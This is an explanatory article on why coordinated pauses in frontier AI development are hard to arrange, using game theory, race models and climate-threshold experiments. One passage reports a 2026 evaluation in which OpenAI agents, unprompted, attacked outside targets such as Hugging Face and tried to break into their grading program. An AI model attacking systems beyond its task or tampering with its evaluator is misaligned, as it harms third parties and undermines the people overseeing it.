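# Why coordinated pauses in frontier AI development are hard to organise, and what failed attempts do to later ones

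## What is a coordinated pause, and who would have to agree to it?

A coordinated pause is an agreement among the leading AI developers, or the states that host them, to stop some defined part of their work at the same time. As of early December 2026, nobody had carried one out. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. It came back in the summer and autumn of 2026, this time with some heads of AI laboratories among those asking for a slower pace.

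A frontier developer is a company or state programme that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. Training is the stage before anyone can use a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data on many thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations can afford to do this at frontier scale. Two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), lead the field. The others include Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (which some news agencies now call SpaceXAI) and several Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto thought these others would struggle to catch the two leaders.

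### Pausing alone, pausing together, and pacing

A pause is unilateral when one developer stops without any commitment from its rivals. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend).

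OpenAI had already gone further in September, when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Two leading developers had therefore each stopped some of their work in the same autumn, but this was not a coordinated pause because neither stop depended on the other company doing the same. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, complain that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot tell whether the others are slowing down too.

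Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes two ways a developer can stop alone. A developer that is ahead can work on safety for as long as its lead lasts, which he calls "burning a lead". Or it can drop out and accept falling behind, while those still in the race continue to create the danger. The first option gives a developer little time at present. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

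Pacing is looser than a pause. It means holding capability progress to a rate that safety work can match, without necessarily stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

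In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replied that this reason seems to concern an American pause that China does not join. He asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. That question is worth asking anyone in this debate, because a person can oppose a unilateral pause without opposing a coordinated one.

A moratorium is a temporary, declared halt to an activity, either voluntary or imposed by law. A publicly announced coordinated pause would be a moratorium. A national law that banned the largest training runs for a year would also be one, even if no other country did the same.

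### What would stop, and when

People who favour a pause can mean different things by it. Large training runs are the most familiar target. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to stop the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest.

A second target, much more prominent in 2026, is AI research done by AI systems. Developers increasingly use their current models to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next ones. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. A halt here could restrict only what a new model may work on, leaving ordinary training and sales alone. Lotz reports that Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei would like the law to require a wait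 of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Diario TI.

Developers could also restrict internal use, meaning what they do with a model inside the company before or apart from any sale. A rule about releases would not have stopped the evaluation in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. As Amodei describes it, nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them.

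Some executives would find it easiest to hold back releases. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers somewhat, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, because an unreleased model can still help to build its successor.

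Proposals differ over timing as well:

- **An immediate pause** starts now. The 2023 letter is the standard example.
- **A conditional pause** starts when a test gives a certain result. Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing adequate safeguards. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI points out that they did not say where the first threshold should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.
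- **Building the ability to pause** means preparing the inspections, measurements and legal powers now and deciding later whether to use them. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes".

The last of these has drawn the broadest support inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A later copy lists 1,386 names. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop, which helps explain how Amodei could sign, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, even though he regards an actual pause as a mistake. Their signatures therefore do not amount to votes for a pause.

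### Who would have to take part

A pause would first need the agreement of the American companies, because they train the most capable models. If one of them were left out, it would take the lead, and the others would know this before they signed. Partial agreements are easier to get. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, joined six governments in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns when systems go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

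Chinese developers matter to a pause because they are close enough behind American ones to benefit if only the Americans stopped. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. thezvi thinks the effective lead is larger, especially if one considers how far China would advance the frontier after reaching it. The size of the gap is better evidence of how quickly Chinese developers can follow than of how well they could lead. If Amodei's figure is right, though, American companies could lose their whole lead in a pause of a year or more that covered only them.

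Governments matter because they can force an unwilling company to pause, and can permit rivals to make agreements that the law might otherwise obstruct. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination among companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within one country, because solving coordination problems among private parties is a large part of what states are for. No equivalent authority exists over countries, and he is unsure that anyone should want one.

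Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set the pace of AI development, and notes that Amodei's own company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it.

The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have so far been unwilling to agree to a pause. Neither has agreed to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Washington does not want to lose its edge over China. Other governments can call meetings and draft standards. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its main guardrails include human control and independent checks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw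 a line in the sand*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports a British push of this kind but adds that it would need the US and China on board.

The firms that make the chips and own the data centres could also help, even if they don't want a pause. Frontier work depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith sees as a significant source of leverage. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed to use it. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Governments would have to impose this mandate, but the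 researchers think it could work because a few companies dominate the main stages of chip production.

### Free riding and defection

In a collective-action problem, everyone in a group would gain if all of them did something, but each has a reason not to do it. Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* gives the example of a city that wants a subway. Every resident would be better off if all paid a small amount towards it, but each would also like to keep the money and ride anyway, which works as long as most of the others pay. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free riding, and if everyone tries it, the subway doesn't get built.

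AI developers contribute to shared safety by holding back. Suppose four developers stop large training runs for six months and spend the time learning to control their models, while a fifth carries on. The fifth shares in whatever safety the others achieve, can read whatever they publish, and gains six months on them. Juvshik concluded in 2023 that goodwill would not be enough and that only enforceable rules would work.

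Free riding describes the advantage, while defection is the act of continuing development, openly or secretly, while others keep to a restraint that they have agreed on or that everyone expects. A company can defect by training in full view of its rivals, even if it never promised anything, or by signing an agreement and then training a model in an undeclared data centre. Secret defection is harder to deal with because the others may keep waiting without knowing that the reason for their restraint is gone.

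The subway comparison is limited because a resident who dodges the fare does not make the train more likely to crash, while a developer that races ahead may endanger itself along with everyone else. If the developer believes it is running that risk, it has less reason to defect than the fare-dodger does.

### Why people disagree about it

Supporters of a pause point out that safety research takes time. If each generation of AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which could lead to human extinction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls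 for global action*. Some opponents think a pause is unnecessary, either because they consider loss of control very unlikely or because, like Amodei, they believe careful developers can build AI safely. Others think a pause would be harmful because it could delay medical and economic benefits and let authoritarian states catch up. Carlsmith, who wants the world to have the ability to slow AI development, worries that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and that progress might build up during a pause and then arrive all at once, before the world had adapted to it.

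### The main attempts so far

- **March 2023:** Signatories of an open letter ask all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **May 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promise to set risk thresholds and to hold back models that they cannot keep below them.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
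- **July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies ask the US government to help build the means of pacing automated AI research.
- **September 2026:** Amodei proposes a three-step plan for pacing, and Altman and Musk endorse the idea.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI suspends training and evaluation of its most capable models.
- **September 2026:** The White House moves to set up an AI incident hotline with China and issues a voluntary accord with leading AI companies.
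- **October 2026:** Academic researchers propose a ten-year stop on frontier training, enforced through chip design.
- **November 2026:** Six governments and ten companies back the Paris call, without the US, China, Google or Meta.
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic discloses its six-week training delay, OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds, and Burnham calls for a G20 agreement.

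## Why does a developer keep going when it would rather everyone slowed down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard. Both companies have kept training new models.

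Hypocrisy is one possible explanation. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers two others, which have very different implications for whether a coordinated pause could work.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

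**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Trust doesn't change this, because A would still gain a point by racing even if it were certain that B would pause.

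People often describe the AI industry as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is a much harder case than nuclear weapons were.

The description depends on the 4 in the table, which assumes that a developer racing alone wins the prize and escapes the danger. But unlike the fare-dodger on the subway, that developer may endanger itself too. If this shared danger cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which restraint is the best choice for a player who is confident enough that the others will restrain themselves.

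**Assurance game**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice depends on what it expects from B. Let p be the chance that B pauses. Pausing gives A an average payoff of 3p, and racing gives it 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. Pausing is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or when p is at least 50%. At 60%, pausing is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40%, pausing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so A races even though it would much rather both paused.

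More rivals make this harder. Suppose A has five, each decides independently, and a pause is worth having only if all five join. A still needs to be 50% confident that the pause will hold. If each rival is 80% likely to pause, the chance that all of them do is only about 33%. To reach 50%, each has to be about 87% likely to pause (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). Independence is a pessimistic assumption, though, because companies watch each other. If one announcement would bring in all the rest, five rivals are not much worse than one.

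If a company head says that a pause by everyone would be better than a race by everyone, we can't tell which game he is in, because that is true in both tables. His answer to what he would do if he were sure the others would pause is more informative. Hassabis answered more or less that question in a way that fits the assurance game, although he gave up nothing by saying so.

### What changes the game

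Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out a general form of this calculation when all three were at OpenAI. They were writing about companies' spending on safety, and only incidentally about delay, but a pause has the same structure. Cooperation is the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is a company's payoff if both cooperate, b its payoff if it cooperates alone, c its payoff if it defects alone, and d its payoff if both defect. They derive five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which is p itself. The other four change the payoffs, and so change how much trust a company needs. Here is what each does to the assurance game above, where the starting figure was 50%:

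| Factor | Example of a change | Confidence then needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: joint restraint is worth more | a rises from 3 to 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure: restraint alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage: defecting alone gains less | c falls from 2 to 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside: a race is worse for everyone | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

Regulators and courts mostly affect the last two rows, through fines and liability for harm. Fining a developer two points for racing alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma above into the assurance game. Customers who will pay more for safer products make restraint more rewarding. Companies can also try to lower the stakes themselves. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

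They also point out that an assurance game is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Anything that fixes the prisoner's dilemma would also fix the assurance game, but complete trust, for example, would fix only the assurance game.

Closely matched leaders make cooperation harder, because each could gain a lot by defecting. This is a problem if, as Amodei has remarked, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Repeated interaction helps, since companies can then reward restraint and punish defection, and Askell and colleagues think that single-round games like the ones above probably make the problem look worse than it is. But they add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round. They also concede that being first may not be worth much, as companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers. If so, developers would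 have less reason to race.

### Racing by cutting safety

A developer that races instead of pausing can also take fewer safety precautions, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses, once, a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

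How far the teams cut safety depends on what the paper calls enmity. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, as long as it works. At enmity 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 1 and maximum capability is 2, which means capability can vary twice as much as safety.

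| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because a team in a large field will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. A larger field is then safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

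Information also increases the danger, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. When everyone can see everyone's capability, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.1 gives it a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. In the model, it is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If capability matters little and enmity is low, it may be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

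Each team in this model acts only once, so it can't slow down, see whether a rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. This makes the model less useful for thinking about a pause.

### A race in which firms can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that each choose, at every moment, a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress.

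Safety also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. One can think of it as the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions are ready for. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below this safety threshold. Above it there is a hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, which may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety. If the firm is already above the threshold, pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up.

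In this model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. A firm that races advances its capability at speed 1, while a firm that paces advances at speed g to stay level with safety.

Now take the simplest case, in which the hazard above the line is a constant λ and both firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but they may lose everything at the rate λ. A constant risk of losing everything has the same effect on the value of future profits as a lower growth rate. With a discount rate r, which measures how much less the firm values later profits, the two values are:

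- both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the number under the line for racing is at least as large as the one for pacing. The r cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Racing is worth more to both firms than pacing unless the hazard is big enough to cancel the extra growth they would get from racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3), pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.43 at a hazard of 0.3, the same 0.40 at 0.5, and 0.36 at 0.8.

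With a constant hazard, this condition also marks where pacing first becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing only its own strategy. Below that point, pacing can't last, because a firm that races gets at least what it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does.

But the fact that pacing has become possible does not rule out racing. Suppose a firm has a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what. By slowing to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α in its own profits, and its rival gives nothing in return. All it gets is a safe spell until the rival catches up. That is worth having only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 with the same figures. So there are three regions:

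| Hazard | With the figures above | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cut-offs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

A firm in the top row doesn't want everyone to slow down, because it expects to earn more in a race even after accounting for the danger. A developer that would like a joint slowdown but races anyway belongs in the middle row, where the firms are in something very like the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this region, with a hazard that rises as capability outpaces safety but is equivalent in value to a constant 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing when the rival draws level, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit. If it races from the start, it earns 0.3448. The difference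 is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the firm racing.

If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.5 means about a 39% chance of disaster in the first year, and a hazard of 1.0 means about 63%. These figures depend on the values assumed for α and β, so they are not estimates of the real risk. An α of 2 means that a firm developing at full speed against a stationary rival would multiply its profits about sevenfold in a year, and halving both α and β would halve both cut-offs. The broader result is that firms of this kind tolerate a lot of danger, because they count only the profits they would lose themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

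Faster safety progress also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cut-offs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms give up less by waiting for safety when it moves almost as fast as they do.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

All this assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival is, which it can't do while the rival's newest model is only in internal use. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, a capability becomes visible to the rival, and produces profits or danger, only when it is deployed.

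A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing pulls ahead during the lag before its rival reacts. If pacing means working at a fraction g of top speed, the firm gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. It keeps that lead because both firms run at the same top speed once the rival finds out. With g at 0.5, a six-month lag gives the firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

In the middle region, pacing therefore holds only if the lag is short enough. Putting the same figures and a constant hazard into their formula, with a year as the unit of time, the longest lag that pacing can survive is:

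- about one month at a hazard of 0.6
- about four months at a hazard of 0.8
- about seven months at a hazard of 0.9

Pacing cannot survive below the lower cut-off, however short the lag, but it can survive any lag above the upper one. All developers racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so better visibility makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. Verification is much harder between states that might cheat.

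### Does transparency help or hurt?

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes pacing easier. Both results can hold because the models differ in what developers learn and what they can do with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are before it makes its only choice. The leader can use this knowledge to work out how much safety it must give up to win, but nobody can use it to reward restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, a firm learns what its rival has been doing and can respond. The prospect of that response keeps both firms from speeding up.

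Real transparency measures provide some of both kinds of information. A leading developer can use a public league table of model capabilities to see how close its rivals are, whether or not anyone has promised anything. Reports on whether companies are keeping to a promised pace are closer to what Fudenberg and Koh have in mind. Armstrong and colleagues themselves acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach an agreement.

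*Racing to Ruin*, the July paper, models firms that can't restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rival is the kind that would never stop. They race until disaster strikes if trust is low, while two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high. At middling levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and Fudenberg and Koh show that faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and let the rival stop first, but if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore backfire among companies that half trust each other, as the American ones probably do.

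### Not knowing where the danger begins

In the September model, both firms also know where the safety threshold is. Real developers don't know at what level of capability they would lose control of an AI model, or whether such a level exists. Climate economists have studied a similar problem in experiments with people.

In theory, a known threshold partly substitutes for a treaty. If crossing it would be bad enough, each country has its own reason not to be the one that pushes the world over. As Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

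Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 to cover possible losses. Students could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member suffered the catastrophe, a loss of about €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

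Ten groups played each version of the game:

| Threshold (chips) | Loss to each student | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Where the table gives a range, the students knew only that range when they contributed, and a computerised wheel picked the value afterwards. They cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know at what point it would begin.

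Suppose a group has contributed exactly enough to meet a known threshold of 150 chips. A student who holds back one €1 chip saves €1 but sets off the catastrophe and loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who contributes the chip. With the usual €0.05 return, the student gets €0.20 for €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma.

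Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. When students knew both the threshold and the loss, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, and the average student pledged nearly 16 chips but gave fewer than 8.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed if uncertainty about the tipping point was small enough and fail if it was larger. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports the results of an experiment by the same pair with narrower ranges. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, 40% of groups avoided catastrophe. When the range was 140 to 160 or wider, none did. Comparing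 the price of an extra chip with its value to the buyer gives the same dividing line. In the narrowest range, an extra chip cuts the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer, more than the chip's price. In the range from 140 to 160, it is worth only €0.80, less than the price.

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning could help groups that began without knowing the exact threshold. They put 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six and had them contribute over ten rounds. At first, the groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning improved cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent catastrophe.

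AI developers are much more like the students who faced the wide range. They disagree by far more than 10% about where the danger lies, if they agree that there is one. The experiments suggest that agreeing on how terrible a loss of control would be is not enough to make developers hold back. They also suggest a problem with OpenAI's proposal that laboratories agree on capability thresholds. The students respected the number 150 because missing it cost them €15, not because they had agreed on it. A threshold that companies set for themselves carries no such penalty, so someone would have to add one.

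The comparison with AI has limits. The students played for small sums, and in the 2012 game they contributed only once. Climate efforts also add up, so one student can make up for another who gives too little, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models the danger depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead. That makes a single defector more damaging in AI. But it may also give a leader a stronger reason for restraint, since a developer racing alone knows that it is creating all of the danger.

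### Could the company heads simply agree?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, published on the AI Impacts blog in April, doubts that any of this is the real obstacle. She names four people who say that AI poses a huge risk but are building it anyway, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four talked and decided they wanted one, and whether they couldn't win over the other people they need or work out how to check on each other. In response to the objection about China, she asks whether anyone has tried offering its leader something he wants.

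The assurance game supports Grace more than it supports the people who dismiss her question. Each of her four needs to think each of the other three is about 79% likely to pause, or 84% if the pause also depends on China's leader. That is a high level of confidence, but people who can phone each other might reach it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, one round of non-binding talk was enough for most groups to coordinate when the threshold was known.

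One answer is that these men have less freedom than their titles suggest. Hassabis runs part of a much larger company. Altman and Amodei depend on investors who expect rapid progress and on staff who could leave for a rival. Musk owns more of his company, but he needs outside capital too. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on the story investors tell about AI. A chief executive who stopped his company's main work might lose his job. These pressures are a serious constraint on a long pause, but a weaker excuse for not pausing briefly, given that Anthropic paused for six weeks on its own.

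Another reply is that the four want different things. If a company head believes that his own methods will produce a safe AI and that a rival's won't, he may regard losing the race as the main danger. In the terms of the tables above, he then prefers racing alone to pausing together, which puts him back in a prisoner's dilemma. A good deal therefore depends on how much developers differ in carefulness and whether they judge each other fairly. Overconfidence about winning would have a similar effect.

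The company heads would still need help from governments that have not wanted a pause. Grace would say that this is something the company heads have to negotiate and doesn't show that they would fail.

Events since April have given her some support. Fudenberg and Koh record that Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei's September call for pacing, so all four people she named have now publicly said they favour a slower pace. They still had no agreement by early December. That counts against the idea that a shared wish is enough, but it is a weak test of her proposal, because endorsing an essay is very different from negotiating a pause. A company head who says he would stop if the others did is not describing a prisoner's dilemma, and it is fair to ask him what he has done to find out whether they would.

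## Are those who act alone the less careful ones?

A developer that keeps training while its rivals hold back may be the most reckless of them, but it may also be just as careful as the others. A group of equally careful, well-meaning people will tend to include someone who goes ahead with a harmful act, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse.

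One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Austin thought a few would do little harm, but the population exploded and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits there and had not, but one person's mistake was enough to cause the damage.

### How the curse works

In the model, each of several people can carry out an act that has the same effects whoever does it. Its true value to the world is V, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate of V is equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Everyone wants what is best for the world, so each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

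Suppose the act is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then goes ahead only if their error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. In a group of five, the chance that everyone holds back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so at least one person acts 58% of the time. In a group of ten, someone acts 82% of the time.

More generally, if F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, at least one of N people takes the harmful act with probability 1 − F(−V)^N. As long as each person has some chance of misjudging the act, F(−V) is less than 1. Raising it to a higher power pushes it towards zero, and so pushes the chance that somebody acts towards certainty. The same formula gives these figures for acts that are less or more harmful:

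| True value of the act | One person acts | At least one of five acts | At least one of ten acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |

Whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate in the group, which tends to rise as the group grows, even though the average gets closer to the truth. When the act is worth −1, the highest of five estimates is about +0.2 on average, and the highest of ten is about +0.5. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

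Nobody in this model is careless or selfish. The person who acts is as good a judge as the others but made the largest error this time. So if someone acts alone against their peers' judgement, that is a reason to think they have overrated the act, but not yet a reason to think they are less careful.

The curse is strongest when people's errors in estimating the harm are large compared with the harm itself. Estimates of the danger from AI vary enormously even among people who build it, which suggests that AI development belongs in the top half of the table.

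The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block something that needs everybody. Suppose a coordinated pause has a true value of +1 and requires five developers. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so at least one refuses 58% of the time. This problem is separate from developers' incentives to race, and it would remain even if every company head stopped caring about profit.

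### Ways to lift it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good in a situation like this should become less willing to act (or to spoil) alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. There are several ways to do that.

The obvious remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But people don't always know who else could act, and sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information at all, as when scientists wonder whether to publish a dangerous discovery. People also often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

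A person can instead correct their own estimate, much as a sensible bidder offers less than they think an item is worth. They ask what the act would be worth if theirs were the most favourable estimate in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for acts whose true values are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. With this higher threshold, a group of four takes an act worth −1 about 9% of the time, down from 50% without the correction, and still takes an act worth +1 about 94% of the time.

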